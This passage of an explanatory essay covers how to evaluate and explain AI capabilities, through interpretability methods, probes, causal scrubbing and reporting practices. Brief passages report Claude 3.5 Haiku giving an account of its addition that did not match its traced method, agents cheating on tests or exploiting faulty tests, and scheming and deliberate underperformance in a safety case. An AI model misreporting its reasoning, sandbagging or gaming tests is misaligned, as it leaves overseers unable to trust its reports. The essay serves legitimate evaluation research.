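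A network's design influenced which method it learned. The Clock has to multiply its inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Clock to the Pizza.

Even on this simple problem, most of the networks didn't fit either description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy placed numbers on circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left a detailed analysis of those methods for later.

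### What later studies changed

Later work has supported the basic finding about addition and shown that the method isn't limited to small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained to add numbers shown as pictures. The model also represented numbers with repeating waves and combined them using trigonometric identities.

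*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the various circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task) are versions of one abstract algorithm. If so, the Clock and the Pizza, which are different methods when described in detail, are the same method at a more general level. The two networks would still fail in different ways when they lose circles.

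*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, while those trained on modular addition used only a few. This made multiplication look like a different and less interpretable process. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool used for the analysis, which suited addition but not multiplication.

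The networks had learned to turn multiplication into addition. When p is prime, there is a number whose powers leave every remainder except zero when divided by p. If p is 7, for example, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1.

Dividing successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, a network can add their positions in this list, second and third, to get 5. The fifth number is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Once the researchers used a tool suited to multiplication, they found a few clear frequencies, as in addition. A failure to find structure inside a model may therefore reflect the method of analysis more than the model.

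### How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training data, and they may not learn one tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four openly available models, including Llama3-8B, short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts of each model that produced the answer.

The researchers' main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that component mattered to the answer. The components they identified in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the score of the correct answer.

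About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, did most of the computation in the later layers. Many responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Each made some answers slightly more likely, and their combined effect usually made the correct answer the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic.

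The researchers tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons belonging to one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and fell less on prompts where it didn't. This is good evidence that the rules help cause correct answers, and that several of them contribute to each answer.

The explanation was much less useful for predicting which sums the model would get wrong. The researchers compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. Slightly more neurons with relevant rules were associated with the incorrectly answered prompts, although the researchers had expected that fewer rules might apply to them. The rules did give the correct answer slightly less total support on those prompts. An evaluator could use this explanation to say what kind of process produces the answers,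 but not to predict reliably whether the model will get a particular sum right.

The study also covers only numbers that are a single token, one of the units into which a model divides text, so Llama3-8B's numbers went no higher than 1,000. Models that process each digit separately might use a different method. The study doesn't explain what happens when a model writes out its working or runs a program.

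*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mixture of simple processes in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how the model added 36 and 59. Some features (patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept) estimated the rough size of the answer. Another responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and made answers ending in 5 more likely. The same feature was active when the model needed such a sum for another task, such as working out a year in a citation.

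When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the researchers had traced a different one. Anthropic uses this to raise the general question of whether the steps a model writes are the ones it took. An evaluator who accepted the model's account would expect the model to handle any sum to which carrying applies. However, the model gave this explanation after its answer, and a model that writes out its working first may rely on what it has written.

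### Probes and control tasks

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with a probe. An evaluator could record model B's activations as it processes each fault report and train a probe on them to sort the faults into familiar and unfamiliar. Even if the probe were right 95% of the time, that would not show that the model recognises familiar faults, because the probe is also a classifier and may have learned to sort the reports itself.

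Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to check for this. They studied probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

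A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives the results for three probes. The simplest, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each label. The other two add a hidden layer of artificial neurons.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
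| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons can also learn nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe could also memorise many of the random labels.

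Selectivity can also change how parts of a model compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise their labels.

That explanation also points to a weakness in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe learned random labels with 74% accuracy. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If the activations identify each word clearly, they already contain much of what a probe needs to learn the labels.

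Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in their main analysis did better than their controls, so the real probes had detected something beyond position.

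In the repair example, the evaluator would need to control for length as well as memorisation. If most familiar faults had short reports, a probe could succeed by detecting short reports. The evaluator could shuffle the labels among reports of the same length and measure how much of the probe's accuracy remained.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model's activations genuinely encode a property. Even if that is right, the model may not use that information. A model could encode whether a fault is familiar and write the same repair either way. Similarly, the accuracy of the probe that Nayan and colleagues trained to detect test prompts doesn't show that the information affected the model's behaviour. In Sullivan's terms, there is still link uncertainty between what the probe detects and what the evaluator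 wants to explain.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information inside the model and observing the output. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to the model instead of the task.

Lindsey and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answers Austin when a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. An output classifier would give the same result in either case.

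The researchers built a replacement model, which approximately reproduces the original model's calculations using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used it to draw a graph of how features affected one another. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

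The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude. They ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered Sacramento, the capital of California. The experiment showed that changing which US state the model represents changes its answer, whereas a probe could have shown only that Texas was detectable in the activations.

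Lindsey and colleagues explain that some of the internal changes they measured were bound to match the graph because of how they carried out the intervention, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's output. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these examples capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

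An evaluator could apply the same approach to model B. Suppose the evaluator found features active only when a fault resembled a published one. If suppressing them cut B's success rate on familiar repairs from 90% to about 10% and left its rate on unfamiliar repairs at 10%, that would be strong evidence that B's success on familiar repairs depended on those features. If neither rate changed, the features might be a by-product of reading the report. If both rates fell, that would suggest the intervention had damaged the model generally. The evaluator would still need a reliable classifier to tell these results apart.

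### Testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, a method researchers at Redwood Research worked on, tests a complete explanation instead of one component. The explanation must specify which details of the input matter to each part of the model. The researchers then replace each part's activations with activations from other inputs that share those details. For example, if a group of neurons responds only to whether the first number is even, its activations for 14 should work just as well when the first number is 226. If the model performs about as well as before, the explanation passes.

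But someone could pass this test by claiming that every detail of the input matters to every part of the model. The claim allows no replacements, so the model loses no performance. Such an explanation is useless to an evaluator because it doesn't rule anything out.

The test goes wrong here because it checks whether the parts and details in an explanation are sufficient, but not whether they are all necessary. Nanda and colleagues checked both when they removed the five circles and then removed everything else. Redwood's researchers have also experimented with a way of finding explanations by automatic optimisation that partly addresses the problem. An evaluator could prefer explanations that allow more replacements, but would then have to decide how much lost performance to accept.

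The result also depends on the test inputs. If one fault report in 10,000 contained a phrase that made the model write a harmful change, an explanation that omitted this would lose at most 0.01 percentage points of average performance, so it would pass easily despite being wrong about the most important case. Testing on the full range of training data would help, but the average could still hide a rare failure, and users may give the model inputs unlike any in its training.

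### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation may pass even a demanding test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and check each one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for each of the two combinations that should give 1.

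The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers removed different neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for each in the network. An algorithm counted as a match only if changing one of its steps had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network, so this kind of causal evidence didn't identify a single algorithm.

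The problem is smaller for evaluators than it looks from these numbers, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and an evaluator may not care which neurons carry out a step. XOR also has only four basic input combinations, so researchers have few chances to tell explanations apart. When the team trained networks on more logical operations at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell.

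The problem persisted in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

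Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On a practical view, an explanation of a model is good enough if people can use it to predict and control what the model does. Some people may feel they don't understand a model while incompatible explanations of it remain.

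The choice between explanations matters to an evaluator when they lead to different predictions about a hypothetical case. Suppose that suppressing one set of features stops model B from repairing a familiar fault. The features might store that particular fix, or they might belong to a general skill that B uses for all faults of the same type. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can suppress the same features and test B on other faults of that type. B should still be able to repair them if the features store only the one fix, but should fail if the features belong to the general skill.

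## What evaluations should report beyond accuracy

An evaluator who has varied the tasks or examined the model's internals may know much more about model B than its pass rate shows. But the people who decide whether to release or buy B usually know only what the evaluator reports. They would learn most of what they need if the evaluator reported six things besides the pass rate, each of which would expose a mistake that can go unnoticed when accuracy is high.

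### Six additions to the pass rate

Evaluators should report the classifier's sensitivity and specificity for each model and type of task, measured on that model's own outputs. Without these figures, a new model can seem to have improved when its failures only look more competent. Many researchers report nothing of this kind. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of problem, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

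Caban proposes minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when graders always agree. He suggests 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide a deployment. Higher minimums make sense when more is at stake, but alpha also depends on the share of outputs that succeed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the classifier in the repair example would have an alpha of about 0.85 if half the repairs worked and 0.39 if 2% did. Evaluators would do better to set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity instead.

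Evaluators also need evidence that the result changes when the capability does. One check is to delete a line that a working repair needs and see whether the classifier rejects the broken repair. Another is to run the whole evaluation on a system that clearly lacks the capability. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. The benchmark's designers could have discovered this by running such an agent themselves.

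A random sample of transcripts, each labelled with the apparent cause of its success or failure, can reveal that a model copied a published fix, exploited a faulty test, refused the task or ran out of tokens. A small sample will show the common causes but may miss rare ones. A cause absent from 50 random transcripts could still account for up to about 6% of results, at 95% confidence.

Language models can help with the reading, but people have to check their work. Caban had three models classify the same 55 papers and quote a sentence to support each answer. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations weren't in the papers. Agreement among Caban and the three models was 0.83 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether the paper had used a suitable one. Transcript reviewers will probably also agree more readily on events, such as the model opening a page that contains the fix, than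 on why a repair succeeded, so they should record the two separately.

An evaluation report should define the capability precisely enough for someone else to test it, and list the task demands that the evaluator measured. Carro and colleagues recommend stating the system's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, the settings, the tools and any limit on tokens or queries. Without these details, readers could compare scores that describe different things, such as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3.

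Before testing a model under new conditions, evaluators should write down what they expect and store the prediction where they can't alter it, because people can easily fit an explanation to results they have already seen. A useful prediction is specific enough to be wrong, such as a success rate of 20% to 40% without internet access. It should also come closer to the result than a prediction that nothing will change.

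Evaluators should also say what they don't understand and what their claim doesn't cover. This makes it harder for readers to extend the result to other programming languages or to treat every failure as proof of inability.

### A completed report

The report below uses invented figures for model B, which succeeds on 90% of familiar repairs and 10% of unfamiliar ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Given a faulty Python program of up to 20,000 lines and a written fault report, B removes the fault without breaking anything else. |
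| System and conditions | B, version 1.0, without fine-tuning. Code search, internet access, 200,000 tokens and one attempt per task. |
| Task demands | Familiarity (resemblance to a published fix) and length of repair. Engineers rated both before the test. Length had no clear effect. |
| Pass rates | 81.6% of 500 familiar faults and 13.4% of 500 unfamiliar ones. |
| Classifier's error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 for both kinds of fault, from 100 working and 100 failed repairs by B of each kind. |
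| Corrected success rates | Familiar: 90% (interval 83% to 97%). Unfamiliar: 10% (4% to 16%). |
| Checks on the verdicts | The classifier rejected 84 of 100 working repairs after engineers deleted a necessary line. It kept its verdict on 99 of 100 after they renamed variables. An agent that changed nothing passed 3 of 1,000 tasks. |
| 50 accepted attempts | B adapted a fix it had found online in 31 and traced the fault itself in 12. Three repairs didn't work. Reviewers couldn't identify the cause in 4. |
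| 50 rejected attempts | B misdiagnosed the fault in 29, ran out of tokens in 9 and refused in 4. Five repairs did work. Reviewers couldn't identify the cause in 3. |
| Registered predictions | 200 new familiar faults without internet access: predicted 20% to 40%, observed 58%. 200 newly written unfamiliar faults: predicted 5% to 15%, observed 11%. |
| Not understood | How B repairs familiar faults without the internet. It may remember published fixes or have a general skill for common faults. |
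| Limits of the claim | No evidence on other languages, larger programs or other tools. The failures don't set an upper limit on B's ability, because some came from refusals and the token limit. |

In the transcripts, B found fixes online in 31 of the 50 accepted attempts, which suggested that it depended heavily on them. A developer who relied on the transcripts alone might have counted on blocking internet access as a safeguard. But B still repaired 58% of familiar faults without the internet, so it can often do without the published fix. The middle of the predicted range missed this result by 28 percentage points, hardly better than the 32-point miss from assuming that B would stay at 90%. The evaluator's explanation was mostly wrong, and readers know this only because the report includes the failed prediction.

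The classifier caught 95% of B's ordinary failures but only 84% of the deliberately subtle failures in the check with deleted lines. A future model that makes subtler mistakes could therefore get a pass rate that is too high.

### The Evaluation Card and understanding-based evaluations

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) proposes an Evaluation Card with four entries. In the first three, evaluators state what a higher score means, whether the tasks depend on distinct skills, and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed. For the fourth, they repeat the analysis under other plausible theories of the capability where feasible, and explain any differences.

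Jo and Wilson show why the choice of theory matters by comparing several analyses of seven openly available models' answers to eight kinds of task. In one analysis, poor film recommendations could only be explained by a low score for social reasoning. In another, which added world knowledge as a skill, many of the same errors were attributed to that instead, so social reasoning scores were markedly higher. Someone who saw only one of these profiles could easily mistake an assumption of the analysis for a fact about the model.

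The card covers the definition of the capability more thoroughly than most proposals do, and its final entry would show when a conclusion depends on a single analysis. But it has no entry for the classifier's error rates, the causes visible in transcripts, or predictions made in advance, so an evaluator could complete it without being able to explain any of the successes.

Hubinger proposes a more demanding kind of test, the understanding-based evaluation, which would check whether developers understand what sort of model their training produced, and why. Hubinger would combine this with capability tests, so that developers of more capable models had to show more understanding. He doesn't want to prescribe a method, and would accept evidence from outside interpretability research. He explains in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that his main concern is alignment.

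The proposal lacks a test, as Hubinger acknowledges. He considered asking developers to predict how their model would behave in new situations, but they could do this by training a similar model and watching what it does. Developers who predict correctly in cases they can check also might not do so in dangerous cases they can't safely try. He has suggested that, if AI progress is slow enough, developers could instead be required to explain each failure after it happens. This would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't help if the first failure were too severe to recover from.

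### Official guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest among official documents to requiring several of the six additions. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, applies to signatories whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. These signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations and how they tried to elicit the model's capabilities. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

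The samples let outsiders judge the results for themselves, but five is very few. Five random samples have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing a cause behind a fifth of all results. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The code calls for scientific rigour in general terms, but it doesn't specifically require a classifier's error rates or predictions registered in advance.

In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a draft of voluntary guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. None is devoted to explaining why a model succeeded, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

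Two other NIST documents fill some of the gaps. In one, NIST used explicit statistical models to analyse 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It estimated how difficult each question was and how accurate the language models would be beyond the particular questions in each benchmark. The difficulty estimates help evaluators find odd questions, but don't explain why a model gets them wrong. The other document, a draft NIST released in August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A company could use it to test repairs on its own programs, which would make the result easier to apply there.

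NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated evaluations. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have no guidance on what a pass rate implies.

Transcript analysis addresses part of this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on this method, in which evaluators search records of a model's runs for refusals, tool failures and unintended shortcuts that a score would not show. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a December write-up by NIST's AI centre on how models can cheat in tests of agents. Transcript analysis is the best way to find out what happened in a run, but evaluators still have to rerun the task to learn what the model would have done without a shortcut.

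### Testing the people who decide

A good report doesn't help if the person making the decision can't use it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about this with safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but reviewers now have less time, and AI can produce a case that seems coherent even if nobody understands it.

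Their method adds two documents. One is the Understanding Basis, which draws on Elgin's account of understanding. In it, experts on the system explain whether the safety argument is coherent, supported by evidence and consistent with outside knowledge. They also identify the argument's simplifications and assess whether these are close enough to the truth for the decision at hand.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement about four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of an alternative. For each, they must show they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and say how they would revise it. They may rely on someone else's understanding if they can justify doing so. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends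 on it. One entry in the trial was the 1 in 10,000 probability in the safety case's main claim. The decision-maker had no idea how anyone had arrived at that number, and the decision depended on it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wanted an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. Four team members played the experts and decision-makers. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. That case assumed Google's oversight, which a customer wouldn't have. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, while the researchers took "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's case to mean losses of more than $1 billion.

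The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Barrett and colleagues consider this their main finding, because trying to show enough understanding had improved both the decision and the system's design. That is plausible, but the people who ran the trial were also developing the method, and they didn't compare it with an ordinary safety review of the same length. Their other trial only sketched how the method might apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI.

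They also devised tests for decision-makers but haven't run them. In one, an expert prepares hidden changes to the situation, such as halving the capacity of the human reviewers, and the decision-maker writes down what would follow from each. To pass, the decision-maker must give a correct or well-reasoned answer for at least five of six changes. In another, the decision-maker must find errors that an expert has planted in an analysis. Someone who had only memorised the safety case would probably do badly on both.

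Some of the tests need more work. One prediction test requires only that the prediction and the outcome be recorded before anyone compares them, so a wrong prediction would pass. Decision-makers would mark some of their own answers. The researchers say they devised tests for all five abilities on all four subjects, but the entry for revising the safety argument is marked "Test not yet developed".

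The method mainly tests whether people understand the case for a decision, not whether anyone can explain the model's capability. It could still expose a missing explanation. For example, the team noted that Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness included no precautions against deliberate underperformance and might have measured something else. Evaluators could use the six additions to supply the evidence, and a version of Barrett and colleagues' tests to check that the decision-maker understands it.

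### When detection is enough

An explanation is worth obtaining only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a company gains $100 from each working repair and loses $50 on each failed one, because an engineer has to check it. The company should use model B if more than a third of the model's repairs work.

If 70% of the company's faults are familiar, B should repair about 66% of them with internet access and 44% without it. The company should use B either way, so it doesn't need to know how B uses the internet. If only 30% are familiar, B should repair about 34% with internet access and 24% without it. B is then barely worth using with access and not worth using without it, so a company that blocks access needs to know how B uses the internet.

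Decision-makers can list the explanations that the evidence leaves open and work out the best action under each. If the best action is always the same, detection is enough to choose it. An explanation missing from the list could change the result, so this method works best when mistakes are easy to reverse.

A reliable output classifier often works for detecting dangerous capabilities. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, the developer has good reason to restrict access before anyone knows how the model did it. A failure doesn't justify a decision in the same way, because the model might have succeeded with a different prompt or harness. A success also doesn't show which restriction would work. For model B, blocking the internet would have been much less effective than it appeared from the transcripts.

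Some developers use benchmarks only as a quick guide while improving a model, and may see little point in stating a theory of capability. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but point out that even a rough guide involves assumptions about which differences matter. These assumptions do the most harm when someone else uses the scores for another purpose, such as supporting a claim about safety. Others care only whether a benchmark predicts real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that easily interpreted scores can't replace such predictions, but argue that a clear account of the capability helps people see what a score predicts.

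### Cost and false confidence

Understanding a capability takes time, and developers release models often. Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks on a safety case that still lacked evidence for its new controls. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after suspecting that the model had a Critical capability.

The six additions would take less work than a full safety case. The sample report required 400 labelled repairs and 100 transcripts. If each took an engineer an hour, ten engineers could finish in just over a week. Much of the other work, including the task ratings and the definition of the capability, would carry over to the next model, but the labels would have to be redone because that model may make different kinds of mistake. Even this may be too much work for a small developer or a minor update.

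A deeper objection is that there is no agreed test of understanding, so requiring evaluators to show it might reward people who write well. A member of Barrett and colleagues' team noticed this risk during the trial and warned that a strong argument can make people feel they understand something before they do. Language models make the problem worse because they can give a convincing account of almost any result, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described a method of addition it hadn't used.

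This is a good reason to give little weight to written explanations on their own. It is a weaker objection to registered predictions, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on how well it is written. A correct forecast still doesn't prove understanding, since, as Hubinger points out, people can predict without understanding. But decision-makers can benefit from an imperfect test if it often reveals a lack of understanding. For example, the sample report's explanation of B's successes sounded reasonable until the evaluator disconnected the internet.

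### Which decisions need which evidence

For routine screening, such as comparing versions of a model during development or choosing a tool whose work people will check, evaluators should define the capability, list the test conditions and state the limits of their claim, all of which take little time. They should also run an agent that does nothing, label enough of the current model's outputs to notice a large change in the classifier's error rates, and read a few dozen transcripts. They can usually leave out registered predictions and separate error rates for each type of task.

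Evaluations should include all six additions when they inform decisions with severe consequences, such as releasing a model that may have dangerous capabilities, removing a safeguard, or letting a model work unsupervised on equipment that could injure someone. The predictions should cover the conditions the model will meet in use, including the safeguards the developer intends to rely on. Someone outside the development team should plant errors for the decision-maker to find, then grade the answers. If the decision depends on the model being unable to do a task, evaluators should also fine-tune the model on that task.

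A screening result close to a danger threshold should trigger a fuller evaluation. If there isn't time for one, the developer can still add safeguards in response to an unexplained success, but shouldn't remove any in response to an unexplained failure.
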